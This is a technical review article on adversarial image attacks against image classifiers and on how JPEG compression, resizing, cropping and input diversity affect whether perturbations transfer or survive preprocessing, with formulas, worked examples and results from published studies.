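# Input transformations and the transfer of adversarial images: JPEG compression, resizing and input diversity

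## How transfer attacks work, and where image transformations enter

An adversarial image is a picture altered, usually too faintly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In most of this research the model is an image classifier, a neural network that takes in a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. If x is the original image, y its correct label and f the classifier, the attacker wants a perturbation δ, a grid of small numbers to add to the image, for which f(x) = y but f(x + δ) ≠ y.

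The budget ε normally caps the change to any single pixel value. Digital images store each value on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets every value change by up to 16 levels. This budget is common in experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) went no higher than 16 because changes of that size look like faint noise, if viewers notice them at all.

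Computing a good perturbation requires access to a model's internals, which attackers often lack for the model they want to fool. So they compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they do have access to, and send the resulting image to the target. If the target also gets it wrong, the attack has transferred. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute this to different models learning similar decision boundaries around a given image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, point out that transfer attacks are appealing in practice because the attacker sends the target no trial queries, a series of unusual requests that its operator could notice.

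An attacker's image rarely reaches the target model unchanged. A website may recompress the upload, and software usually resizes the image before passing it to the model. Such processing can stop a perturbation from working. Attackers have also used the same kind of processing when computing perturbations, which can make them transfer better.

### Computing the perturbation

The basic attacks all change an image's pixels to raise the loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the model gives the correct label y of image x a lower probability. The model's weights, which training adjusts to lower the loss, stay fixed. The gradient ∇J(x, y) gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises.

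Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one-step gradient-sign attack:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model, this is the best the attacker can do within that budget. Suppose the model's output is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves further. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with weights of average size 0.001 and a budget of 16/255, the shift is about 9.4. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero because its positive and negative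 contributions cancel on average.

Networks are only roughly linear, and the gradient at x becomes a poor guide some distance away. The iterative attack that Kurakin and colleagues proposed therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

x₀ = x
xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y)) }

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and took 20 steps when ε was 16.

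Dong and colleagues added momentum, a memory of earlier gradients:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇J(xₙ, y) / ‖∇J(xₙ, y)‖₁
xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁) }

The running total g starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it is kept at each step. Setting μ = 0 gives the plain iterative attack, while μ = 1 keeps all earlier gradients at full weight. Because gradients vary a lot in size between steps, the rule divides each one by the sum of the absolute values of its entries before adding it to the total.

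Dong and colleagues argue that momentum improves transfer. In their account, a single step underfits the surrogate because it relies too heavily on the linear approximation, while plain iteration overfits because it greedily climbs to a local peak of the surrogate's loss that other models do not share. Momentum averages over steps, which steadies the direction. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran all three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-type images with a budget of 16/255, using ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate. Their attack success rates, in per cent, are given below, where ViT is a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture:

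| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| Iterative | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

Plain iteration succeeds almost every time on the surrogate but does worst of the three methods on every other model, which is consistent with overfitting to the surrogate. Adding momentum improves transfer, but its lead over a single step is modest here, at 3.3 percentage points on VGG-16. In 2017 Dong and colleagues reported a larger gap for images made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4, with success rates of 48.8% for momentum and 28.2% for a single step. The size of the gain evidently depends on which models are paired.

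These rules describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label and reduces the loss for that label, so the plus sign before α becomes a minus.

Both surrogates and targets can be adversarially trained, meaning that the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. A model trained this way is called robust, and one trained only on ordinary images is called standard. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut a network's error rate on one-step adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial images transferred better from the robust network to the standard one, which misclassified 40.9% of them, than in the other direction, where the error rate was 19.6%.

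### Two places for a transformation

Let t, the preprocessor, stand for whatever the target system does to an image before its model receives it. The system then outputs f(t(x + δ)) rather than f(x + δ). Some preprocessors are necessary because, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains, most models accept only one input size. The widely used networks VGG19 and ResNet, for example, take 224×224 pixels. Other preprocessors are defences. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) lists JPEG compression, blurring and reducing the number of colour levels among the methods people have used to try to remove perturbations before an image reaches the model. The preprocessor can also be a physical process. Kurakin and colleagues printed their adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and gave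 the photographs to the classifier.

The other place a transformation can enter is the attacker's loop. At each step the attacker transforms a copy of the current image, feeds it to the surrogate, and uses the gradient of J(T(xₙ), y) instead of the gradient of J(xₙ, y), where capital T is the attacker's transformation. The chain rule carries the gradient back through T to the untransformed image, which the attacker then updates. The final image has not gone through T, which affects it only by changing δ. The best-known example is input diversity, which applies random resizing and padding with some probability at each step. It comes from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018).

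The transformation t inside the attack loop need not match the target's transformation T, though the two are easy to confuse because they are often the same operations. Xie and colleagues took random resizing and padding from an earlier defence, which had applied them at the target. An attacker may resize images inside the loop and then face a target that compresses them or leaves them unchanged.

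### What JPEG, resizing, cropping and padding do

JPEG is the most widely used format for photographs, and it saves space by storing fine detail less exactly. An encoder works through these steps:

1. It converts each pixel from red, green and blue into one brightness value and two colour values. Usually it also halves the resolution of the two colour channels in each direction, because the eye resolves colour less finely than brightness.
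2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values and subtracts 128 from every value, so that they centre on zero.
3. It applies the discrete cosine transform to each block. For a block with values p(i, j), where i and j run from 0 to 7, the transform computes 64 coefficients
F(u, v) = ¼ · c(u) · c(v) · Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i, j) · cos[(2i+1)uπ/16] · cos[(2j+1)vπ/16],
with c(0) = 1/√2 and c = 1 otherwise. Each coefficient measures how much of one fixed wave pattern the block contains, from completely flat (u = v = 0) to the finest checks (u = v = 7).
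4. It divides each coefficient by the matching entry of a quantisation table, Q(u, v).
5. It rounds the results to whole numbers.

After that the encoder packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. The decoder multiplies them by Q(u, v) and reverses the other steps, but it cannot recover what the rounding removed. With a divisor of 16, a coefficient of −415 becomes −25.9, rounds to −26 and comes back as −416, while a coefficient of 7 becomes 0.44 and rounds to zero. Quantisation tables generally hold larger divisors for finer patterns, so rounding affects fine detail most.

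The quality setting, from 1 to 100, scales the table. In the Independent JPEG Group's common software, quality 50 uses the standard's example table unchanged, and quality 75 halves its entries. At quality 75, the divisor of 16 becomes 8, so the coefficient of 7 is decoded as 8 instead of 0.

Resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old pixels near the corresponding spot. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one old pixel, bilinear averages four, and bicubic averages sixteen. When plain bilinear interpolation shrinks an image from 896×896 pixels to 224×224, each new pixel depends on only four of the sixteen old pixels it replaces, and the other twelve have no effect. Anti-aliasing fixes this by widening the average to include every old pixel.

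Software libraries differ in whether they apply anti-aliasing by default when shrinking an image. According to *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default at the time to attacks on the downscaling step, whereas skimage had anti-aliasing switched on. Such attacks change only the pixels that the resizer reads, so that the image turns into a different one when it shrinks. They are separate from transfer because they exploit the resizer and would work with any model behind it. However, they show that "the target resizes to 224×224" does not fully describe t.

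Cropping keeps a rectangular window of the image, often the centre, and discards the rest, including any perturbation there. Padding adds a border, usually of zeros, which shifts the picture on the model's input grid.

Resizing, cropping and padding are linear apart from a final rounding of pixel values, so the transformed image t(x + δ) equals t(x) + t(δ), and the effect on the perturbation δ can be calculated separately from the image x. JPEG compression is not linear because of its rounding step, so whether part of the perturbation survives depends on the image it was added to.

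### What the attacker knows about the preprocessor

An unaware attacker computes the perturbation as if the target had no preprocessor. With J as the surrogate's loss, the attacker looks for the δ within budget that maximises

J(x + δ, y).

An aware attacker who knows the exact preprocessor maximises

J(t(x + δ), y).

Some preprocessors draw their settings at random, and sometimes the attacker knows only the range of likely settings, for instance that the target recompresses at a quality between 50 and 90. The sensible aim is then a high average over the distribution D of possible transformations:

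E over t drawn from D of J(t(x + δ), y).

This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). In practice, the attacker estimates the average from a sample of randomly drawn transformations. Input diversity is similar, but Xie and colleagues distinguish it from EOT because it aims to keep the perturbation from overfitting the surrogate, whereas EOT aims to make the perturbation withstand the transformations. Input diversity also uses a single random transformation per step, without averaging. An attacker can use it without knowing anything about the target's preprocessor.

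An attacker may also know the model but not the preprocessor, or the reverse. Kurakin and colleagues had every weight of the classifier they attacked but made no allowance for the printer and camera. They therefore described their success rates as a lower bound on what an attacker who modelled the camera could reach. Similarly, a defence tested only against attackers unaware of it may do worse against those who account for it. *MissClick* (2026), a study of models that read a screenshot and return the point to click, separately tests JPEG at quality 75 and blur against perturbations computed without them, and limits its conclusion to that case. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) describes simple preprocessing defences as largely ineffective once attackers adapted to them.

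To adapt to a transformation t, the attacker needs a gradient through it. For the linear operations, the attacker can compute this gradient exactly. Rounding is harder because its output stays constant and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and is no use to the attacker. Attackers usually apply the real compression on the forward pass and use a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

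### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the target gets wrong, and it depends on which images are counted. Suppose an attacker makes adversarial versions of 100 images, and the target labels 80 of the originals correctly and 20 wrongly. It mislabels 60 of the adversarial versions, 42 made from the originals it got right and 18 from those it got wrong. Over all images the success rate is 60%. Over the images that the target first classified correctly, it is 42 out of 80, or 52.5%. Some researchers count only images that the surrogate also classified correctly. If that leaves 70 images and the target gets 35 of their adversarial versions wrong, the rate is 50%. An attacker who changed nothing would have a success rate of 20% by the first method and zero by the other two.

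Papers calculate success rates over different sets of images. Wang and colleagues' formula covers every attacked image. Xie and colleagues picked 5,000 images that every network in their test classified correctly, reasoning that attacking an image the model already gets wrong means little. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, state which images each of their tables covers, and their results show why this should be reported. For one pair of models, switching on input diversity lowered the success rate by 16.2 percentage points over all images and by 19.0 over those that the target classified correctly. The drop over all images is smaller because they include some that the target gets wrong with or without input diversity.

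Kurakin and colleagues used another measure for transformations, the destruction rate. It covers the images that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and gives the share that the model classifies correctly again once the adversarial versions are transformed. If JPEG compression corrected the classification of 14 of the 42 images in the example, the destruction rate would be 33%. The success rate over the 80 images would fall to 35%, provided that compression did not cause the model to misclassify any of the other 38. The destruction rate would not include such errors.

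A preprocessor can also cause mistakes when there is no attack. In the *MissClick* tests, JPEG at quality 75 lowered the accuracy of one model, OS-Atlas, on unaltered screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25%. If researchers count errors over all images, they include these mistakes in the attack's success rate. Counting only images "first classified correctly" prevents this only if the researchers also apply the preprocessor to the originals when checking them.

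## Theory: what a transformation does to a perturbation

A preprocessor t acts on the perturbation δ as well as on the image. When δ is small, its effect on the output is roughly linear:

t(x + δ) ≈ t(x) + Aδ

A is the Jacobian of t at x, a matrix with one row for each output pixel value and one column for each input pixel value. Each entry gives the change in one output value per unit change in one input value, so Aδ is the perturbation that reaches the model. Cropping, padding and resizing are linear before pixel rounding, so the formula is exact for them and A is the same for every image of a given size, but JPEG requires a separate calculation.

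### What an unaware attacker loses

Put the surrogate behind the preprocessor, and let g be the gradient of its loss at the transformed image t(x). To first order, adding δ raises the loss by

gᵀAδ = (Aᵀg)ᵀδ

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The loss rises fastest in the direction Aᵀg, which is the gradient at t(x) passed back through the preprocessor. An unaware attacker follows the gradient at x instead. That gradient comes from the wrong image, and the attacker has not passed it back through t.

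Part of the resulting perturbation may do nothing. The perturbations for which Aδ = 0 form the null space of A, and t discards them completely. Any δ splits into a part δ₀ in the null space and a part δ₁ at right angles to it, and only δ₁ affects the model. But δ₁ may also point away from Aᵀg. Suppose the budget limits the Euclidean length ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The attacker then gets this fraction of the best possible gain:

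(‖δ₁‖ / ‖δ‖) · cos φ

where φ is the angle between δ₁ and Aᵀg. The discarded part drops out of the calculation because Aᵀg is always at right angles to the null space. An attacker who keeps 80% of the length and is 60° off course gets 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of the gain.

Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, describe two attacks that each correct one of the two parts of the gradient error. They study defences that rebuild an image from a limited set of patterns, such as smooth waves. If the columns of a matrix B hold the retained patterns, which have length one and are at right angles to each other, then t(x) = BBᵀx and A = BBᵀ. Their filtered gradient attack multiplies the gradient by BBᵀ but takes it at x instead of t(x). Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) takes the gradient at t(x) but replaces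 A with the identity matrix, on the grounds that t(x) is close to x. Part of each BPDA step can therefore still fall in the null space of A.

An aware attacker maximizes J(t(x + δ), y), whose largest value within the budget is by definition at least as high as the value that an unaware attacker's perturbation reaches. This bound needs no approximation, but in practice attacks only search for the maximum and may miss it. The bound also applies only to the surrogate. If h is the target's gradient at t(x), the first-order gain on the target is hᵀAδ, which depends on how well h agrees with g, and knowing the preprocessor does not determine that agreement.

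### Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels

A common pipeline resizes an image to 256×256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224. For the crop, each row of A has a single 1, in the column of a kept pixel, and zeros elsewhere. The null space of A contains every perturbation confined to the discarded border, which holds 65,536 − 50,176 = 15,360 pixels, or 23% of the image.

If an unaware attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, the crop removes 23% of its squared length and leaves 224/256, or 87.5%, of its length. Delivering the same perturbation to the model then takes a total length greater by

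√(256²/224²) − 1 ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. This estimate comes from Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, whose attacks, which query the target, needed 8–16% more distance when they ignored the crop.

Sitawarin and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows about the crop can avoid the waste by attacking the cropped image and then restoring the original border. The squared distance from the original image is the sum of the squared changes to the central pixels and to the border pixels. The attack fixes the central part of this sum, and restoring the border makes the rest zero, so no other full-size image that crops to the same adversarial picture is closer to the original.

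The 14% figure applies when the budget limits the perturbation's total length. Most transfer experiments cap each pixel separately, so changing the border doesn't reduce the change allowed at the centre. In that case, the crop can only hurt an attacker who doesn't know about it by misdirecting the gradient, which was computed on a wider picture than the target receives.

### What resizing discards

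Sitawarin and colleagues also write resizing as a matrix, M. Each row holds the weights that one new pixel gives to the old ones. Shrinking a 1024×1024 image to 224×224 reduces 1,048,576 values per colour channel to 50,176. By the rank-nullity theorem, the null space of M therefore has at least 998,400 dimensions, 95% of the total, whichever interpolation the software uses.

The interpolation method determines which perturbations are in the null space. With nearest-neighbour, the null space contains every change to a pixel that the resizer does not copy. Plain bilinear reads at most 200,704 pixels, so at least 81% have no effect. It also discards patterns that cancel within an average, such as +8 on two pixels and −8 on two others when all four have equal weight. Anti-aliasing gives every pixel some influence, but the null space still has at least 998,400 dimensions. It then consists of patterns,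 mostly fine texture, that cancel when the resizer averages them.

Unlike the crop, this averaging can weaken an unaware attacker's perturbation even when the budget caps each pixel separately. Suppose each new pixel is a plain average of the old pixels it covers, about 21 here. If the attacker changes each old pixel by +16 or −16 with independent random signs, the average change is typically about 16/√21 ≈ 3.5 in size. An aware attacker can give all 21 changes the same sign, so the average changes by the full 16. Independent signs are a simplification, and less cancels where neighbouring pixels tend to change in the same direction.

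An attacker who knows M can work backwards from a perturbation d of the model's input to a full-size perturbation that produces it. Sitawarin and colleagues show that the shortest one is M⁺d, where M⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute when a matrix has no inverse. For nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker puts each change on the one pixel that the resizer copies, and the perturbation's length stays the same. For bilinear resizing with four equal weights, where no input pixel contributes to two output pixels, the attacker puts the same change on all four pixels, which doubles the length. Both results are exact unless the attacker has to clip pixel values to the range 0 to 255 or round them to whole levels.

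Enlarging an image doesn't necessarily discard information. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies every pixel at least once, so its null space contains only the zero perturbation. An attack can still be less effective if the attacker doesn't know about the enlargement, because the gradient is computed on an image of a different size from the one the model receives.

### One JPEG block at quality 50

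JPEG's first loss in a colour image is linear. Halving the colour resolution in each direction reduces the twelve values in each 2×2 square of pixels to six, four for brightness and two for colour, so half the dimensions are lost before any rounding. Greyscale images skip this step, so they show the effect of rounding alone.

If every pixel in an 8×8 block has brightness 128, the encoder subtracts 128 from each, and all 64 cosine coefficients are zero. The cosine transform is linear, so the coefficients of the perturbed block are those of the image plus those of the perturbation, as *Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) notes. The transform also preserves the sum of the squared values. If the attacker changes each pixel by +8 or −8, the squared coefficients therefore add up to 64 × 8² = 4,096. If that total is spread evenly, each squared coefficient is 64, so each coefficient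 has size 8. With random signs, the squared coefficients equal 64 only on average.

A coefficient's step is its divisor in the quantisation table. In the standard table for quality 50, the finest pattern has a step of 99 and the broadest horizontal wave has a step of 11.

| Perturbation of ±8 per pixel | Coefficient | Step | Coefficient ÷ step | After decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 8 | 99 | 0.08 | 0 |
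| Spread evenly | 8 | 11 | 0.73 | 11 |
| Aligned with the finest pattern | 52.5 | 99 | 0.53 | 99 |

A coefficient of 8 stays nonzero if the step is below 16, which is true of only eight of the 64 steps. Three steps are exactly 16, and for those the outcome depends on how the software rounds ties. At the other 53, the coefficient becomes zero.

The last row of the table uses the same budget differently. The signs of the finest pattern form a checkerboard, so the attacker adds 8 to the "white" pixels and subtracts 8 from the "black" ones. Every term in the formula for that coefficient is then positive:

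F(7, 7) = ¼ · 8 · (Σᵢ |cos[(2i+1)7π/16]|)² ≈ 2 × 5.126² ≈ 52.5

The coefficient is more than half the quantization step of 99, so it rounds to one whole step and the decoder returns 99. Compression has made the perturbation larger, and near the middle of the block the decoded change reaches about 24 levels, three times the attacker's budget. At ±7 per pixel the coefficient would be 46, which rounds to zero, and JPEG would return a plain grey block.

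Broad patterns survive at much smaller amplitudes. Adding 1 to each pixel in the left half of the block and subtracting 1 from each pixel in the right half gives the broadest horizontal wave a coefficient of about 7.2. This is more than half the quantization step of 11, so rounding does not reduce it to zero.

An attacker who knows the quantization table can therefore give selected patterns just over half a quantization step each, instead of using most of the perturbation budget on coefficients that round to zero. The patterns must also raise the loss, because one that survives compression, such as a checkerboard, may have little effect on the model's output.

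Liu and colleagues show that with a budget of ε per pixel, no coefficient of the perturbation can exceed 8ε. A quantization step above 16ε therefore always removes the perturbation's coefficient if the image's own coefficient is an exact multiple of the step. For a budget of ±8, the step would have to exceed 128 to guarantee this, but the largest step in the quality 50 table is 121.

### When a coefficient starts away from the rounding centre

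Coefficients in real photographs rarely all start at zero. Suppose one is 45 and its quantisation step is 99. Without an attack, it rounds to zero. If the perturbation adds 8, the coefficient becomes 53 and rounds to one step, or 99, so JPEG has turned a change of 8 into a change of 99. Liu and colleagues identify this extra rounding error as a reason quantisation can fail as a defence.

The outcome depends on the distance to the nearest rounding boundary. If starting values were spread uniformly across the step of 99, a perturbation of 8 would cross a boundary in 8/99, or about 8%, of cases and move the output by 99 each time. JPEG would make the changes rarer and larger, but the average change would still be 8.

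The assumption of a uniform spread fits fine patterns badly. Liu and colleagues approximate each coefficient's distribution by a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. When the step is wide compared with that curve, most coefficients lie well inside the range that rounds to zero, and small perturbations disappear. Saving an image as a JPEG before the attack has a similar effect, because every coefficient then starts on a multiple of its step. Liu and colleagues use this in a defence that compresses the image before and after the attacker can alter it. If both compressions use the same table, the second removes any coefficient of the perturbation smaller than half a step. Resizing the image in between, or cropping it so that the blocks no longer line up, would move the coefficients off those multiples.

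The linear formula also fails for rounding, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. This makes the Jacobian zero too, so the formula wrongly predicts that JPEG erases every perturbation. One remedy is to treat rounding as having a slope of 1 during backpropagation. The uniform case gives this some support, because the average output changes by exactly as much as the input. For a greyscale image, however, the inverse cosine transform then cancels the forward one and A becomes the identity, as in BPDA. The gradient is correctly evaluated at the compressed image, but it carries no information about which patterns will survive compression.

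### The high-frequency explanation

A popular explanation for JPEG's success against some attacks is that perturbations consist mainly of fine, high-frequency detail, which JPEG rounds most coarsely. *Shield* (2018), a defence built on compression, argues that attacks tend to add high frequencies because they are not designed to preserve an image's mix of frequencies. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for protecting photographs against deepfake generators, makes the same claim about perturbations computed without regard to JPEG.

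Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) had earlier proposed, in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, that JPEG images occupy a "JPG subspace", that adversarial perturbations may be at right angles to it, and that compression projects the image back onto it. To test whether any noise of the same size would have the same effect, they randomly shuffled the entries of the change JPEG made to each adversarial image, then added the result to that image instead of compressing it. The images stayed adversarial, so the direction of JPEG's change matters as well as its size.

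But compression largely undid perturbations of one level per pixel and had little effect on those of five or ten. This is evidence against an orthogonal projection, because a linear projection that removes δ also removes 10δ. Rounding fits the results better, since it erases small coefficients but not larger ones. Dziugaite and colleagues left the question open and suggested examining the cosine transform of the perturbations.

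Liu and colleagues found that the one-step gradient-sign attack spreads its perturbation almost randomly over all 64 frequency bands. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that low-frequency perturbations remain after compression, and that removing them requires rounding coarse enough to damage the image.

The frequencies that hold most of a perturbation's energy are not necessarily the ones that fool the model. The sign function, for example, turns a smooth gradient into abrupt jumps between +ε and −ε, which adds high frequencies that the gradient did not contain. If these frequencies contribute little to the attack, JPEG can remove them without weakening it much.

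*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured which frequencies affect a model's output by computing the gradient of the output with respect to the perturbation and averaging its cosine transform over whole validation sets. In standard networks, the influential frequencies were high for CIFAR-10, which has 32×32 images, but low to middling for ImageNet and its reduced version, Tiny ImageNet. The datasets differed similarly in a training experiment, where removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

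Maiya and colleagues also argue that although accuracy may recover after JPEG compression, this cannot show that the attack was mainly high-frequency. Compression, like blurring, removes high frequencies, but the opposite test of removing low frequencies is not very informative, because low frequencies also carry much of what identifies the object.

Later work finds that a perturbation's frequencies also depend on the model and the attack. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that they depend on the dataset and the model's own frequency bias, with Tiny ImageNet mainly vulnerable at low frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) finds that on CIFAR-10 a classifier built on an image generator's internal features was less sensitive to high frequencies than a standard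 network, much as adversarially trained networks are. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), perturbations computed directly on pixels spread into higher frequencies, while those computed through an image generator's internal representation stayed close to zero frequency.

Which frequencies matter to an attack also seems to depend on the model's architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered adversarial images to keep only frequencies below a cut-off, then raised the cut-off. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks' accuracy rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the higher frequencies were restored. With only low frequencies left, vision transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack works through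 middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks and through low and middle frequencies in transformers.

They report the same for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet, which seems at odds with the two earlier findings for that dataset. Their method may explain some of the difference. The filter blurs the whole image, so accuracy is poor at low cut-offs even without an attack, and a low-frequency attack can't reduce it much further.

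The high-frequency explanation describes JPEG's quantization table correctly, but it does not hold for perturbations in general. It fits standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 best, and fits ImageNet, which most transfer experiments use, much less well. Even where it fits well, frequency determines only the size of the quantization step. Whether a component of the perturbation survives also depends on its amplitude and on the image's coefficient at that frequency, as the checkerboard example shows.

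### Optimising over a distribution of transformations

When the preprocessor is random, the Jacobian and the gradient change with every draw. Expectation over transformation therefore maximises the average of J(t(x + δ), y) over t drawn from D, keeping δ within the budget. If t and the surrogate are smooth enough, the gradient of this average is the average of Aᵀg over the draws. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and estimates this gradient by drawing new transformations at each step and differentiating through them. Its attack is targeted and maximises the log-probability of a chosen wrong label, minus a penalty for the average visible difference between t(x + δ) and t(x), which replaces a fixed ε.

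The attacker must know D to optimize this objective, but does not need to know which transformation the target will draw. The attacker must also be able to compute a gradient through each t and have a model to differentiate. In a transfer attack that model is the surrogate, and averaging over preprocessors does not guarantee that the target will respond as the surrogate does.

A fixed central crop always discards the same border. If the crop moves at random, a pixel outside one window may fall inside another, so only changes that every possible t discards are certain to be useless. But a single perturbation must then work across many transformations. Its average loss can't exceed the average the attacker would get by choosing the best perturbation for each t separately, though this bound doesn't give the size of the gap. Athalye and colleagues report that wider distributions of transformations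 generally require larger perturbations. For instance, withstanding rotations of up to 30° takes a smaller perturbation than withstanding rotation, shifting and rescaling together.

If D includes a continuous random change before JPEG compression, such as a small shift in brightness, the average loss can vary smoothly with δ. But the derivative of each rounded sample is still zero, so the average of these derivatives is zero no matter how many samples the attacker draws. The attacker therefore still needs a substitute for the derivative of rounding.

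The attacker's D can also be wrong. Athalye and colleagues could not write down the true distribution of lighting, camera noise and printing errors, so they optimised over an approximation. The network gave their chosen label, "rifle", to 82 of 100 photographs of their 3D-printed turtle, and "espresso" to 59 of 100 photographs of a baseball. In simulation, where the attack and the test drew transformations from the same distribution, their two-dimensional images got the chosen label 96.4% of the time. An approximate D was evidently good enough for these objects, but all the attacks used the target network's own gradients, so they do not test transfer to another model.

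Researchers later used expectation over transformation (EOT) to attack defences that randomise their inputs. Whether input diversity's random transformations improve transfer depends on the bias and variance they add to the surrogate model's gradient.

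## Experiments in which the attacker does not know the transformation

The simplest test of a preprocessor is to compute adversarial images without it, apply the preprocessor to the finished images and count how many still fool the model. In most of the experiments below, the surrogate and the target are the same network with the same weights and differ only in the preprocessor. Most of the researchers were testing defences and report the network's accuracy on attacked images, so high accuracy means the attack failed.

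### JPEG against one-step perturbations

Dziugaite and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75 on OverFeat, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They cropped the ImageNet validation images to 221×221 pixels, added one-step perturbations of 1, 5 or 10 levels per pixel, and compressed the perturbed images. OverFeat classified 58% of the unaltered images correctly.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of the lost accuracy regained |
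|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

Compression more than doubled accuracy at a budget of 5, but the network still got almost three quarters of the images wrong.

In a control that shuffled JPEG's changes into random positions, accuracy at an attack budget of 1 fell from 23% to 7%, so a random change of the same size can add to the attack's damage.

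JPEG compression also lowered the network's average confidence in its original label on unattacked images. Dziugaite and colleagues do not report accuracy on compressed, unattacked images, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 10-point gap at a budget of 1 comes from the perturbation and how much from the compression.

### Photographs, blur and noise

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in their test with printed images. They took the photographs by hand in ordinary indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance, and cropped them automatically using QR codes at the corners of each sheet. Besides the one-step and iterative attacks, they used a targeted iterative attack that pushes each image towards the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

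Each combination of attack and budget used 102 images. One set of experiments used randomly chosen images. Another used only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified with high confidence after it. The table gives the destruction rate, which is the share of successful attacks that printing and photographing undid.

| Attack | Random images, budget 16 | Random images, budget 2 | Selected images, budget 16 | Selected images, budget 2 |
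|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 12.5% | 61.1% | 5.1% | 49.5% |
| Iterative | 40.4% | 71.7% | 60.0% | 80.8% |
| Least likely label | 72.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 93.1% |

Larger perturbations survived better, as they did under JPEG. Survival also depended heavily on the attack, and the attack that was stronger on the digital files survived less well. At a budget of 16, the network's accuracy on the digital files was 1.0% under the least-likely-label attack and 36.3% under the one-step attack, but photographing the images undid most of the least-likely-label attack's successes.

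Selecting only images that the model misclassified with high confidence helped the one-step attack but hurt the iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through subtle adjustments that depend on exact pixel values. The samples are small, but the pattern holds for both iterative attacks at both perturbation limits in the table.

Destruction rates can make a transformation look more protective than it is. With one-step perturbations of 16 levels on random images, accuracy was 36.3% on the digital files and 36.4% on the photographs. Photographing the images undid 12.5% of the successful attacks but caused a similar number of new mistakes. It also lowered accuracy on the unattacked versions from 85.3% to 79.8%.

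To separate the effects that a camera combines, Kurakin and colleagues applied simpler transformations to adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images, made with a perturbation budget of 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of one-step and iterative attacks, and fewer than 20% of least-likely-label attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods, but none destroyed every attack.

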